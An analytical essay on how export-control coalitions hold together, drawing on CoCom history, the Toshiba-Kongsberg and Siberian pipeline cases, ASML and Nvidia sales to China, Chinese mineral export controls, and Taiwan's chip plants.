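American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat had become much less effective.

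The United States had less success when its allies saw no military danger in a sale. In November 1962 it persuaded NATO to ban exports of wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because Britain would have objected in CoCom, the allies' export control committee. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe. West Germany gave up its profit and prevented very little, because the Soviet Union could replace nearly all the pipe it withheld.

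### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Companies are harder to restrain than governments because they bear almost none of the damage their sales do to national security (s is near zero). Only the fear of punishment or a bad reputation will stop them from making such sales.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four more for $10.7 million in 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied computers and software. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines could shape smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers. CoCom banned sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. The larger Toshiba machines had nine, but the company told the Japanese trade ministry they had two and would go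 to a civilian plant, and the ministry approved the export.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion. The range is so wide that nobody can have known much, but even $1 billion would be about 35 times what the Soviets paid Toshiba Machine. American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba said its workers had found similar French equipment in the Soviet Union, the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. The company had an obvious motive, but Norwegian police also concluded that European and Japanese firms had broken the rules for ten years. A Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets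 Told*.

Punishment came slowly. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article from the CIA's internal journal, dates the first American intelligence about the machines to 1986, five years after the first sale. Japan denied the allegations three times before admitting the violation in mid-1987, after American newspapers began publishing the story. A delay that long corresponds to the threshold of 0.87 in the table.

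Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million, several times the value of the two contracts. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. The Reagan administration welcomed new Japanese and Norwegian export laws and opposed further punishment. It argued in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the real problem was weak national control systems.

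Congress punished the companies anyway. *Executive Order 12661* (1988) banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and stopped US agencies from buying from them or their parent companies. By then Japanese firms had become extremely cautious about deals with the Soviet bloc, and a senior American official told The Christian Science Monitor that Japan had a much better system than before.

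### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States tried to punish firms in allied countries for breaking a rule their own governments had never accepted. Western European companies had contracts to equip a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on the gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from supplying rotors for the pipeline's compressors.

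On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that used American licences. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) records what followed almost day by day. France told its companies on 22 July to honour their contracts. In August it formally ordered Dresser France to deliver, although the firm's American parent had told it to stop work. Britain ordered four companies to deliver on 3 August under a law made for such disputes, and the European Community (1982) submitted a formal objection nine days later. When a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, the United States cut the two French suppliers off from all American goods and technology. Within two weeks it decided to limit such penalties to oil and gas equipment.

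Other suppliers were ready to step in. Japan let Komatsu sell the Soviets pipelaying machines similar to those the American firm Caterpillar could no longer deliver, and a Leningrad factory began assembling its own large turbines.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. In *Cold War*, a letter to Margaret Thatcher from the day before, Reagan (1982) wrote that he expected the allies to agree within months on energy supplies, export credits and tighter controls on high technology. He had already lifted an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which Ridl, a site on Russian affairs, argues undermined the legitimacy of the pipeline sanctions. French ministers could reasonably object that the sanctions stopped French companies from selling compressors to Moscow while American farmers were free to sell grain there.

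### What replaced CoCom

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members no longer shared an enemy. The 17 governments agreed in November 1993 to end CoCom, which closed on 31 March 1994, according to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (Arms Control Association, 1997) reports that 28 countries agreed on the new arrangement in December 1995 and adopted its founding document the following July.

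Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on common lists, but each decides alone what to export. No member can veto another's sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains. A government may therefore learn about a partner's sale only after the goods have shipped. The arrangement names no adversary, and Russia has been a member since the beginning. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block them. This is one reason the United States and its allies have set their recent chip controls outside the arrangement.

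American dissatisfaction with the existing export control arrangements dates back to at least 2001, when a study group set up by Congress found that they often failed to protect US security and proposed merging them into a single effective body (International Information Programs, *Congressional Export Controls Study Group's Report*, 2001).

### Why AI is a harder case

CoCom's members gave up much less trade than the members of an AI coalition would. In 1977 they approved $214 million in exceptions to their export controls for all communist countries combined, while ASML alone expects to sell China about €9 billion of machines and services in 2026. The United States could once offer its allies more aid than their trade with the Eastern bloc was worth, but it has no comparable offer for countries that trade with China.

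Companies also have more influence now than in the early Cold War. Armed forces paid for much of the most advanced electronics then, whereas private AI developers buy most of the best chips today. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks said at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight one of his export bills.

CoCom would also have been too slow for AI, because its members usually reviewed their lists every three or four years. Worldwide sales of AI computing power double about every nine months, so they would grow 16-fold between reviews three years apart. A limit that covered only the best chips at one review would probably cover ordinary ones by the next.

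Allies may be easier to keep in step on AI than they were on Siberian gas in 1982. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that European leaders then considered the gas vital to their national interest because it would reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil. Controls on chipmaking tools mainly threaten the income of particular companies. This distinction is fair, although ASML is so large that Dutch ministers may see little difference between its interests and the country's.

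### What members earn from China

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in two years. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's annual reports. The estimate for 2026 combines the 20% share reported in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) with the sales forecast of €44–45 billion in 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

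| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of its total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2026 (forecast) | About €9 billion | About 20% |

ASML's sales to China rose sharply while the Dutch government was preparing and introducing its first export controls. Part of the increase came from Chinese buyers stocking up, but ASML was also filling older Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs. The fall in China's share of sales since 2024 overstates the drop in sales to China, because AI has increased orders from everyone else. In euros, those sales have shrunk by only about an eighth.

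China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44% the following year, while the company's total sales fell. The share was still just over 40% in the year to March 2025.

Most of these sales are legal, so they indicate how much members are tempted to cheat rather than how much they do. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56% this year, and if that holds for China, its sales there bring in about €5 billion before overheads. Suppose the Netherlands would bear 2% of any damage to the coalition, roughly its share of the members' combined economies. Acting alone, it would gain from giving up all of these sales only if they did more than €250 billion of damage a year. Much of the €5 billion goes to foreign shareholders, so the threshold is actually lower, but still far above any damage that ordinary chipmaking tools could plausibly do.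 A ban on only the most dangerous machines would be much easier to justify.

ASML argues that a wider ban would also create a competitor. On 14 October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology. The same day, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). These statements are consistent, because Chinese chipmakers have less reason to build machines they can buy. ASML has an interest in the outcome, but the 1962 pipe embargo did speed up the Soviet Union's development of its own pipe production.

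Allied firms earn less from servicing machines than from selling them. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing tools in China brings in up to 25% of a company's total income. That is far too high for ASML, whose servicing worldwide made up 28% of its sales last quarter. Chinese factories could also replace some of this work by hiring the many local engineers who now work for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Spare parts for lithography machines would be harder to find.

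### Leaks and hedging

Technology can leak from a coalition even when no member government decides to defect. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators questioning Huang on 3 December about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang had by then admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia hadn't known. A Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company.

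Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, and much of this trade passes through its companies. Nvidia's subsidiary there reported $104 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of smuggling, because many customers use Singapore only to pay invoices. The government prosecutes some suspicious deals. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. It treated the case as fraud because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

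Other governments hedge, keeping ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. In July Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Malaysia isn't a member of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has gone further, joining both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led AI organisation. A country that hedges may still keep its promises, but it has something to fall back on if its partners punish it. In the example above, that raised the threshold for cooperation from 0.50 to 0.67.

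### American chip sales to China

The United States asks its allies to give up Chinese orders but has not been a steady partner itself. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It reversed course in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The January 2026 licensing rule put that decision into practice.

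Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, a rough guess, China received about 80,000 of them. Together they would have as much computing power as Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

The company announced on 17 November that it had stopped the sales, although Washington still permitted them. China was already refusing most deliveries, and a researcher quoted by Technopolis News thinks China wants to build demand for its own chips.

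Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on American technology. They can add that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both arguments have some force, but the United States did not need its allies' agreement, whereas any member of CoCom could have objected. The United States collected a share of the profit while its partners bore part of the risk, which counts as defection in the model. The sales also gave the Dutch government an easy reply to demands that ASML stop repairing older machines.

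Allies made similar complaints in the 1970s. In July 1978, President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac permission to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then changed his mind nine months later. A French company eventually won the contract. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that such reversals did not help CoCom function.

### Which remedies have worked

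Compensation worked when it was larger than the trade that members gave up. Washington also tried to persuade Western Europe to buy American coal instead of Siberian gas, but the Europeans went ahead with the pipeline. American ports could handle only a limited amount of coal, and European buyers would have had to pay to convert to it. Today's offers are small compared with the trade at stake. The $250 million that the State Department planned for its Pax Silica Fund is less than 3% of what ASML sells to China in a year. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate's version of the MATCH Act emphasizes positive incentives more than the House's. Incentives on the scale of the 1949 aid, however, would cost many billions.

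Equal rules for all suppliers have a better record, because they reduce q. The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China works because no other country makes them, whereas in 1962 three other countries kept selling pipe to the Soviet Union. Equal rules also address a complaint US executives made in the 1970s, that foreign competitors won the orders US companies had to refuse.

CoCom's members also stayed together by controlling fewer items. They cut the embargo list from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, and the committee survived for another 36 years. A rival can buy whatever comes off the list, so a good test for removing an item is whether anyone outside the coalition sells it. The United States adopted this test in 1988, when Congress barred unilateral national security controls on goods that buyers could get from foreign suppliers, according to the National Academies'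 *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

Threats have tended to work when the allied government already accepted the rule being enforced. Pressure succeeded with Japan and Norway, whose firms had broken such rules, but failed in the 1982 pipeline dispute, where the allies had never accepted the rule. The MATCH Act falls somewhere between these cases. ChinaTalk argues that it differs from the 1982 sanctions because it follows years of negotiation and gives allies time to act. But the Dutch have never agreed to stop servicing machines they sold legally, so they will probably react more as the allies did in 1982.

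Monitoring was CoCom's weakest point. The committee had no inspectors, and officials relied on what exporters told them. Competing companies were often better monitors. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that their companies watched foreign rivals for commercial reasons and acted as unofficial watchdogs. A coalition could give firms a confidential way to report rivals' suspicious sales.

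Chips also allow forms of monitoring that milling machines did not. According to Faisal, Nvidia has said it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the processors for American government audits. This would be shared monitoring only if partner governments had access to the same data, and they may not want to rely on a company that profits from the sales.

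A coalition would therefore do best to start with a short list that applies to every supplier and to put most of its effort into detection. It should threaten only members that break rules they have accepted.

### Early signs of defection

Sales figures give the earliest warning. A sudden rise in orders before a control takes effect suggests stockpiling, and a product whose specifications fall just below a limit is worth checking. Toshiba Machine declared that its machines had two axes, when the ban began at three. Designing a product to fit the rules, as with the H20, is legal, but it may mean that the limit is in the wrong place. Long service agreements also show how the buyer plans to use a machine. Kongsberg signed a five-year agreement with the Leningrad factory.

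Trade records can reveal that goods are being diverted through a third country, as the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers did. Countries often record the same shipment differently, so analysts should compare such figures over several years.

Governments show that they are falling out of step by what they withhold from their partners. In December 1981 France approved a sale of electronic systems to control the flow of gas in the Siberian pipeline and announced that it would not refer the sale to CoCom, saying the equipment was not strategic. A government that starts deciding such questions alone may not have broken any rule yet, but its partners can no longer check whether it has.

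A member's response to an accusation is also a clue to how seriously it takes enforcement. After the United States presented its evidence to CoCom in January 1987, Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, while Japan issued another denial. A coalition could require members to answer accusations by a deadline and provide the shipping documents, but the deadline would have to apply to the United States too.

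## Securing chips and minerals, and Taiwan's place

A coalition that withholds chipmaking tools from China has to protect its own supplies, above all the minerals that China refines and can refuse to sell, and the advanced chips that Taiwan makes.

A supply-chain partnership usually starts by mapping dependencies. Officials ask manufacturers who supplies them, then ask those suppliers the same question, and continue until they find the few plants on which everyone relies. Members can also warn one another of shortages and keep stockpiles, which give them time to respond but don't increase supply. Governments can increase supply by financing mines and plants, guaranteeing a price for the output, or buying jointly so that a new producer has enough customers. These measures cost far more and take years.

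### What China refines

China's lead in refining is larger than its mineral deposits would suggest. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) puts China's share of known reserves at 20% to 52%, depending on the mineral.

| Material | Use in chips and chipmaking | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power chips, radio chips and lasers | 99% |
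| Germanium | Optical fibre and some chipmaking gases | Nearly 60% |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for precise motors | Over 90% |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | About 90% (all rare earths) |

The gallium share, from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, covers newly recovered metal but not recycled scrap. The germanium share is less certain. *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* takes it from the consultancy Project Blue, but Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, warns that most producers publish no figures. China also makes almost 95% of finished magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and minerals.

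Refineries recover gallium while processing aluminium ore, so a country can't produce it just by opening a mine. Most germanium comes from zinc smelters or coal. Smelters outside China are under financial strain because the benchmark fee for smelting copper fell to zero in 2026 and fees for zinc turned negative, according to the IEA. A government that lets a zinc smelter close may unknowingly lose a source of germanium.

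Stockpiling these minerals is cheap because the quantities are tiny. American manufacturers used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025. A full year's supply would have cost about $11 million at that year's average import price of $580 a kilogram, but they held only about two months' worth. The US Geological Survey has estimated that a Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the chip industry. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost all countries outside the main supplier a net total of under $900 million a year. Stockpiling is harder once a shortage has begun, because government buying drives up the price and may require Chinese export licences.

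### China's export controls since 2023

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, ten months after the first American controls on chipmaking tools. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Mining Technology describes the ban as a response to chip restrictions that BIS had issued a day earlier. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China extended its licence requirement to seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. Some carmakers had to cut output or stop production for a time.

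The controls of 9 October 2025 went much further. They covered five more rare earths and some processing equipment, and they applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence even if the controlled material made up only 0.1% of a product's value, and Chinese officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chips case by case. The IEA estimates that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast because it counts the whole value of cars, aircraft and electronics containing the materials.

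China used minerals to win relief from an American technology control. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also suspended the gallium and germanium ban until 27 November. In return, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, the United States delayed its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export controls to companies owned by listed firms.

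The two governments described the deal differently. The White House said China would issue general licences that effectively removed all controls imposed since 2023. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* notes that China's notice suspended the 2024 ban without mentioning the 2023 licensing rules. China also kept the April 2025 licensing requirements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

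Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told senators in July 2026 that the country was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). On 6 November he and the treasury secretary again pressed China's lead negotiator about deliveries (Gulf Times, 2026, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*).

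Three days later, a day before the suspension was due to expire, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January, but kept a ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). By then Trump and Xi had met without agreeing on a longer extension. Greer said that China would have to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington considered extending the pact, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). A manufacturer can't qualify a new supplier in two months, so short extensions leave most of China's pressure in place.

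### One truce, and a member left outside it

China began to withhold minerals from Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan might use force if China attacked Taiwan. In January 2026, Tokyo protested when China restricted exports without specifying the items (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). By June, the curbs had halted supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

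In October, Japanese officials and trading executives warned that a yttrium shortage could disrupt chip production within months. They asked the United States to help persuade Beijing (EconoTimes, *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*, 2026). At a November meeting, 12 experts, including former senior officials, said Japan might have to ration rare earths by company and industry (유, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*, 2026).

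China was therefore easing restrictions on the coalition's largest member while tightening them on another. The United States had negotiated its truce alone. Its partners have good reason to want any future truce to cover all of them. Japan has particular reason, because the United States is asking it to give up more sales of chipmaking tools.

Mineral controls may do less harm than governments fear, though the evidence here comes from a ban on only one coalition member. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) finds that the United States coped well with China's ban by buying gallium from Japan, Germany and Canada and by recycling germanium. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes. But producers outside China recovered only about 9 tonnes of new gallium that year, and Germany stopped producing it in 2016, so much of the imported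 gallium must have been recycled metal, old stock or resold Chinese gallium. Imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds. American buyers benefited from Chinese metal that still reached them through other countries, but a ban on every coalition member would leave fewer countries to resell it.

### The allied response

The United States set up the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 with 13 other countries and the EU to direct investment into mines and refineries. In February 2026 it launched a successor, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), at a meeting of 55 foreign delegations. Resources for the Future's *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026) describes a plan in which members would agree on a reference price for each stage of production and charge tariffs on cheaper imports, so that Chinese producers could not undercut them. In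 July the partners set up two working groups, one for investment and one for policy, but they had not settled how to enforce the prices.

G7 governments were sceptical of Trump's pricing plan for critical minerals. European officials asked who would pay the higher price and how far down the supply chain the support should go, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces sceptical G7, divided industry* (2026). They also became less enthusiastic about using a Pentagon AI model to set prices. France and Canada wanted the G7 to lead the trading bloc, while Washington preferred quick bilateral deals that it could extend later.

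The G7 agreed on easier measures at its summit in Évian that June. Members would align their stockpiles, set up a monitoring platform under the IEA, and limit dependence on any one supplier of rare earths to 60% by 2030, according to Francis (2026), in *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip*. They also pledged to coordinate their response if another country restricted supplies (Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*). Japan's request for American help four months later suggests that the pledge had not yet brought much relief.

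A common price floor would have the same weakness as a common export ban, because each member could gain by quietly selling below the floor. Resources for the Future sees no obvious way to penalise a sovereign state for doing so. Joint purchasing has similar problems, because EU members want refineries at home and may keep the output for themselves.

Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026), in *Critical minerals agreements*, mapped 114 agreements from 2021 to 2026 and warn that such deals may put the supplies of large economies ahead of development in the producing countries. If an agreement brings a country only a mine, its government has little reason to defend the agreement when China offers to build a refinery.

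### Why a mine needs a price guarantee

The firmest price floors so far are contracts between one government and one company. A hypothetical project shows why companies ask for them.

Suppose an Australian company wants to produce 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth material in strong magnets. Operating costs for refining are about 50% higher outside China, according to the IEA's *Policy pathways* (2026), so if a Chinese producer spends $40 a kilogram, the Australian company would spend about $60. If its mine and refinery cost $1.5 billion to build, repaying that over 15 years at 10% interest would take about $197 million a year, or $39 a kilogram.

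| Per kilogram | Price of $110 | Price of $60 | Price of $60 with a $110 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company receives | $110 | $60 | $110 |
| Running costs | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Loan repayment | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Left over | $11 | –$39 | $11 |

At $60 a kilogram, the Chinese producer still earns $20 over its running costs, but the Australian company cannot repay its loan. A bank that considers $60 and $110 equally likely expects an average of $85, below the $99 the project needs, so it refuses to lend. The possibility of a price cut is enough to stop the mine, so Chinese producers may never have to make one.

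A construction grant would not remove this risk. Even if the government paid the entire $1.5 billion, the plant would earn nothing at $60 and would probably close at $55. But grants cost less for a given improvement in expected profits. In the IEA's analysis of rare earth refining, price support raised a typical project's annual return by 2.4 percentage points for about $18 million a year, while grants raised it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million. A guarantee is the better choice for a project that could not survive a price collapse, and a grant for one whose main problem is building costs.

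This has happened in cobalt. Jervois Global, which was developing a refinery project in Finland, announced bankruptcy in 2025. Its troubles began when a Chinese-backed mine opened in the Democratic Republic of Congo and pushed down the price.

Japan has gone furthest in paying to protect its rare earth supply. A joint venture of its government and a trading company has backed the Australian producer Lynas since 2011. In March 2026 the venture committed to buy 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium at no less than $110 a kilogram. If it took all 5,000 tonnes in a year when the market price was $60, it would pay $250 million more than it would elsewhere. If the price exceeds $150, the venture gets 30% of the excess, up to $10 million a year. In return, Japan gets first call on 75% of Lynas's heavy rare earth oxides. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave the American producer MP Materials the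 same $110 floor for ten years.

Such contracts would cost consumers little. The IEA estimates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. A rule requiring carmakers to buy some magnets from outside China could therefore support new producers without much public money. Chatham House's *Trump’s critical minerals commitment problem* (2026) focuses more on durability, and argues that American support will outlast this administration only if it creates agencies with a lasting interest in the policy.

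New supply will arrive slowly. Resources for the Future reviewed announced cobalt and dysprosium projects and concluded that they would not seriously challenge China's position within the next few years. According to the IEA, refineries outside China could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths mined outside China by 2035, and magnet plants could use only a third. Without more of both, miners would still have to send ore to China. Until new supply arrives, stockpiles are the coalition's best protection against another cutoff.

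### New chip plants and what they replace

The coalition depends for chips on Taiwan, whose factories are about 160 kilometres from China at the nearest point. The United States, Japan and Germany have subsidised plants outside Taiwan. The table lists company plans, mostly as of early 2026. A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer process, and a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips.

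| Plant | Process | Planned wafers a month | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first two plants | 4 nm, then 3 nm | Over 50,000 together | Late 2024, then 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third plant | 2 nm and its successor | Not published | By about 2030 |
| Intel Arizona | Roughly 2 nm | About 40,000 | Late 2025 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first plant | 12–28 nm | 55,000 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second plant | 3 nm | About 15,000 | About 2028 |
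| Rapidus Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | About 25,000 | 2027 |
| TSMC Dresden, Germany | 12–28 nm | 40,000 | Late 2027 |

The Dresden plant and the first Kumamoto plant will help makers of cars and industrial equipment, but their processes are too old for leading AI chips, so Arizona matters more for AI. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each chip uses two large pieces of silicon and a wafer yields about 50 good pieces, Nvidia needs roughly 20,000 wafers a month, which one large plant could produce.

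TSMC's first Arizona plant serves Apple and other customers as well as Nvidia, whose newest generation of chips uses a 3-nanometre process that Arizona won't offer until 2027. AI processors made in Arizona must also go to Taiwan for packaging, because the large packaging plants planned for the state are not due before about 2028. For AI chips, a packaging plant would reduce dependence on Taiwan more than a second wafer factory would.

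TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once it completes a $165 billion expansion. Most of the rest would remain in Taiwan, along with the engineers who develop each new process. The new plants would preserve some leading-edge production if Taiwan's were lost, at least for the most important customers, but they can't replace Taiwan this decade.

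### The US–Taiwan terms and Taiwan's limit on exports of technology

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on terms that use tariffs to bring more factories to America. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. Washington would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. The two sides signed a fuller trade agreement in February.

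Under the chip terms, a Taiwanese company building an American plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any special chip tariff. After completion, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month without that tariff during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it sold only to American customers, it would have to make 40% of its chips in the United States to avoid the tariff altogether once the plant was finished.

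Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the same percentage as his goal for moving Taiwan's chip supply chain. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called the goal impossible. Her objection seems right for this decade, because the chain includes hundreds of local suppliers as well as TSMC.

Taiwan also requires TSMC's foreign plants to stay two generations behind its newest process at home, under the "N-2" rule that officials described in late 2025. An earlier version required a gap of one generation. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. The 3-nanometre process is one generation behind that, and the 4- and 5-nanometre family that TSMC makes in Arizona is two behind. When TSMC moves to its next generation in Taiwan, the rule will allow it to make 3-nanometre chips abroad.

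The rule delays production abroad more than it prevents it. Its effect depends on what officials count as a generation, so a coalition that plans to rely on plants in Arizona should ask Taipei for a written definition. American plants could still meet most military and commercial needs with older chips, but AI developers competing for the newest ones would continue to depend on Taiwan.

### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

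The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. On this view, Taiwan's chip industry discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a compelling reason to intervene if it does.

The case for deterrence is that China buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips and could not get them by seizing the factories. TSMC needs foreign machines, chemicals, software and technical support. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its plants inoperable. An attack would also bring sanctions and halt much of China's trade with its largest customers.

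But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and China's leaders treat it as a question of national unity. Economic dependence didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, when Europe was its main gas customer. American export controls have also reduced what China would lose by attacking Taiwan, because Chinese companies can no longer legally buy the best AI chips made there.

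Some people fear that China could gain by destroying Taiwan's chip factories, since its rivals depend on them more, but the gain would be slow. American data centres hold roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, and China uses about 2.8 million. If American growth stopped and China added 880,000 a year, Huawei's expected output for 2026, China would need about 13 years to catch up. Faster Chinese production would shorten that, but chips alone don't give Beijing a strong reason to attack or to refrain.

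The claim that the United States would come to Taiwan's rescue because of its chips is harder to test. An American president would face an economic disaster if Taiwan's plants stopped, which is a reason to prevent a war. Once fighting began, though, the plants might close within days whether or not American forces arrived. US law commits the country to sell Taiwan defensive weapons, but not to fight for it. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to waters near Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was far less important, so it had reasons to support Taiwan that did not depend on chips.

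Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded. The threat would make conquest less attractive to anyone who wanted the plants. But Taiwanese voters would have to agree to wreck their economy, and allies would lose an incentive to help.

Taiwan's opposition politicians have argued that each chip plant in Arizona weakens Taiwan's "silicon shield". Lutnick argues the opposite, that the United States could defend Taiwan more easily if it had its own supply of chips during a war. Both arguments are reasonable, because a country with no other source of chips has more to lose from a war but may also be more afraid to risk one. As long as Taiwan keeps most leading-edge production and all the newest processes, American dependence will fall only gradually, so the Arizona plants probably change the military calculation very little.

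The chip industry has given Taiwan more leverage over friendly governments than over China. In January's tariff talks, Taiwan could offer something few other governments could match, but it loses some of that leverage with each generation of chips it allows to be made abroad. That is a good reason for Taipei to keep the N-2 rule, whether or not chips deter Beijing.

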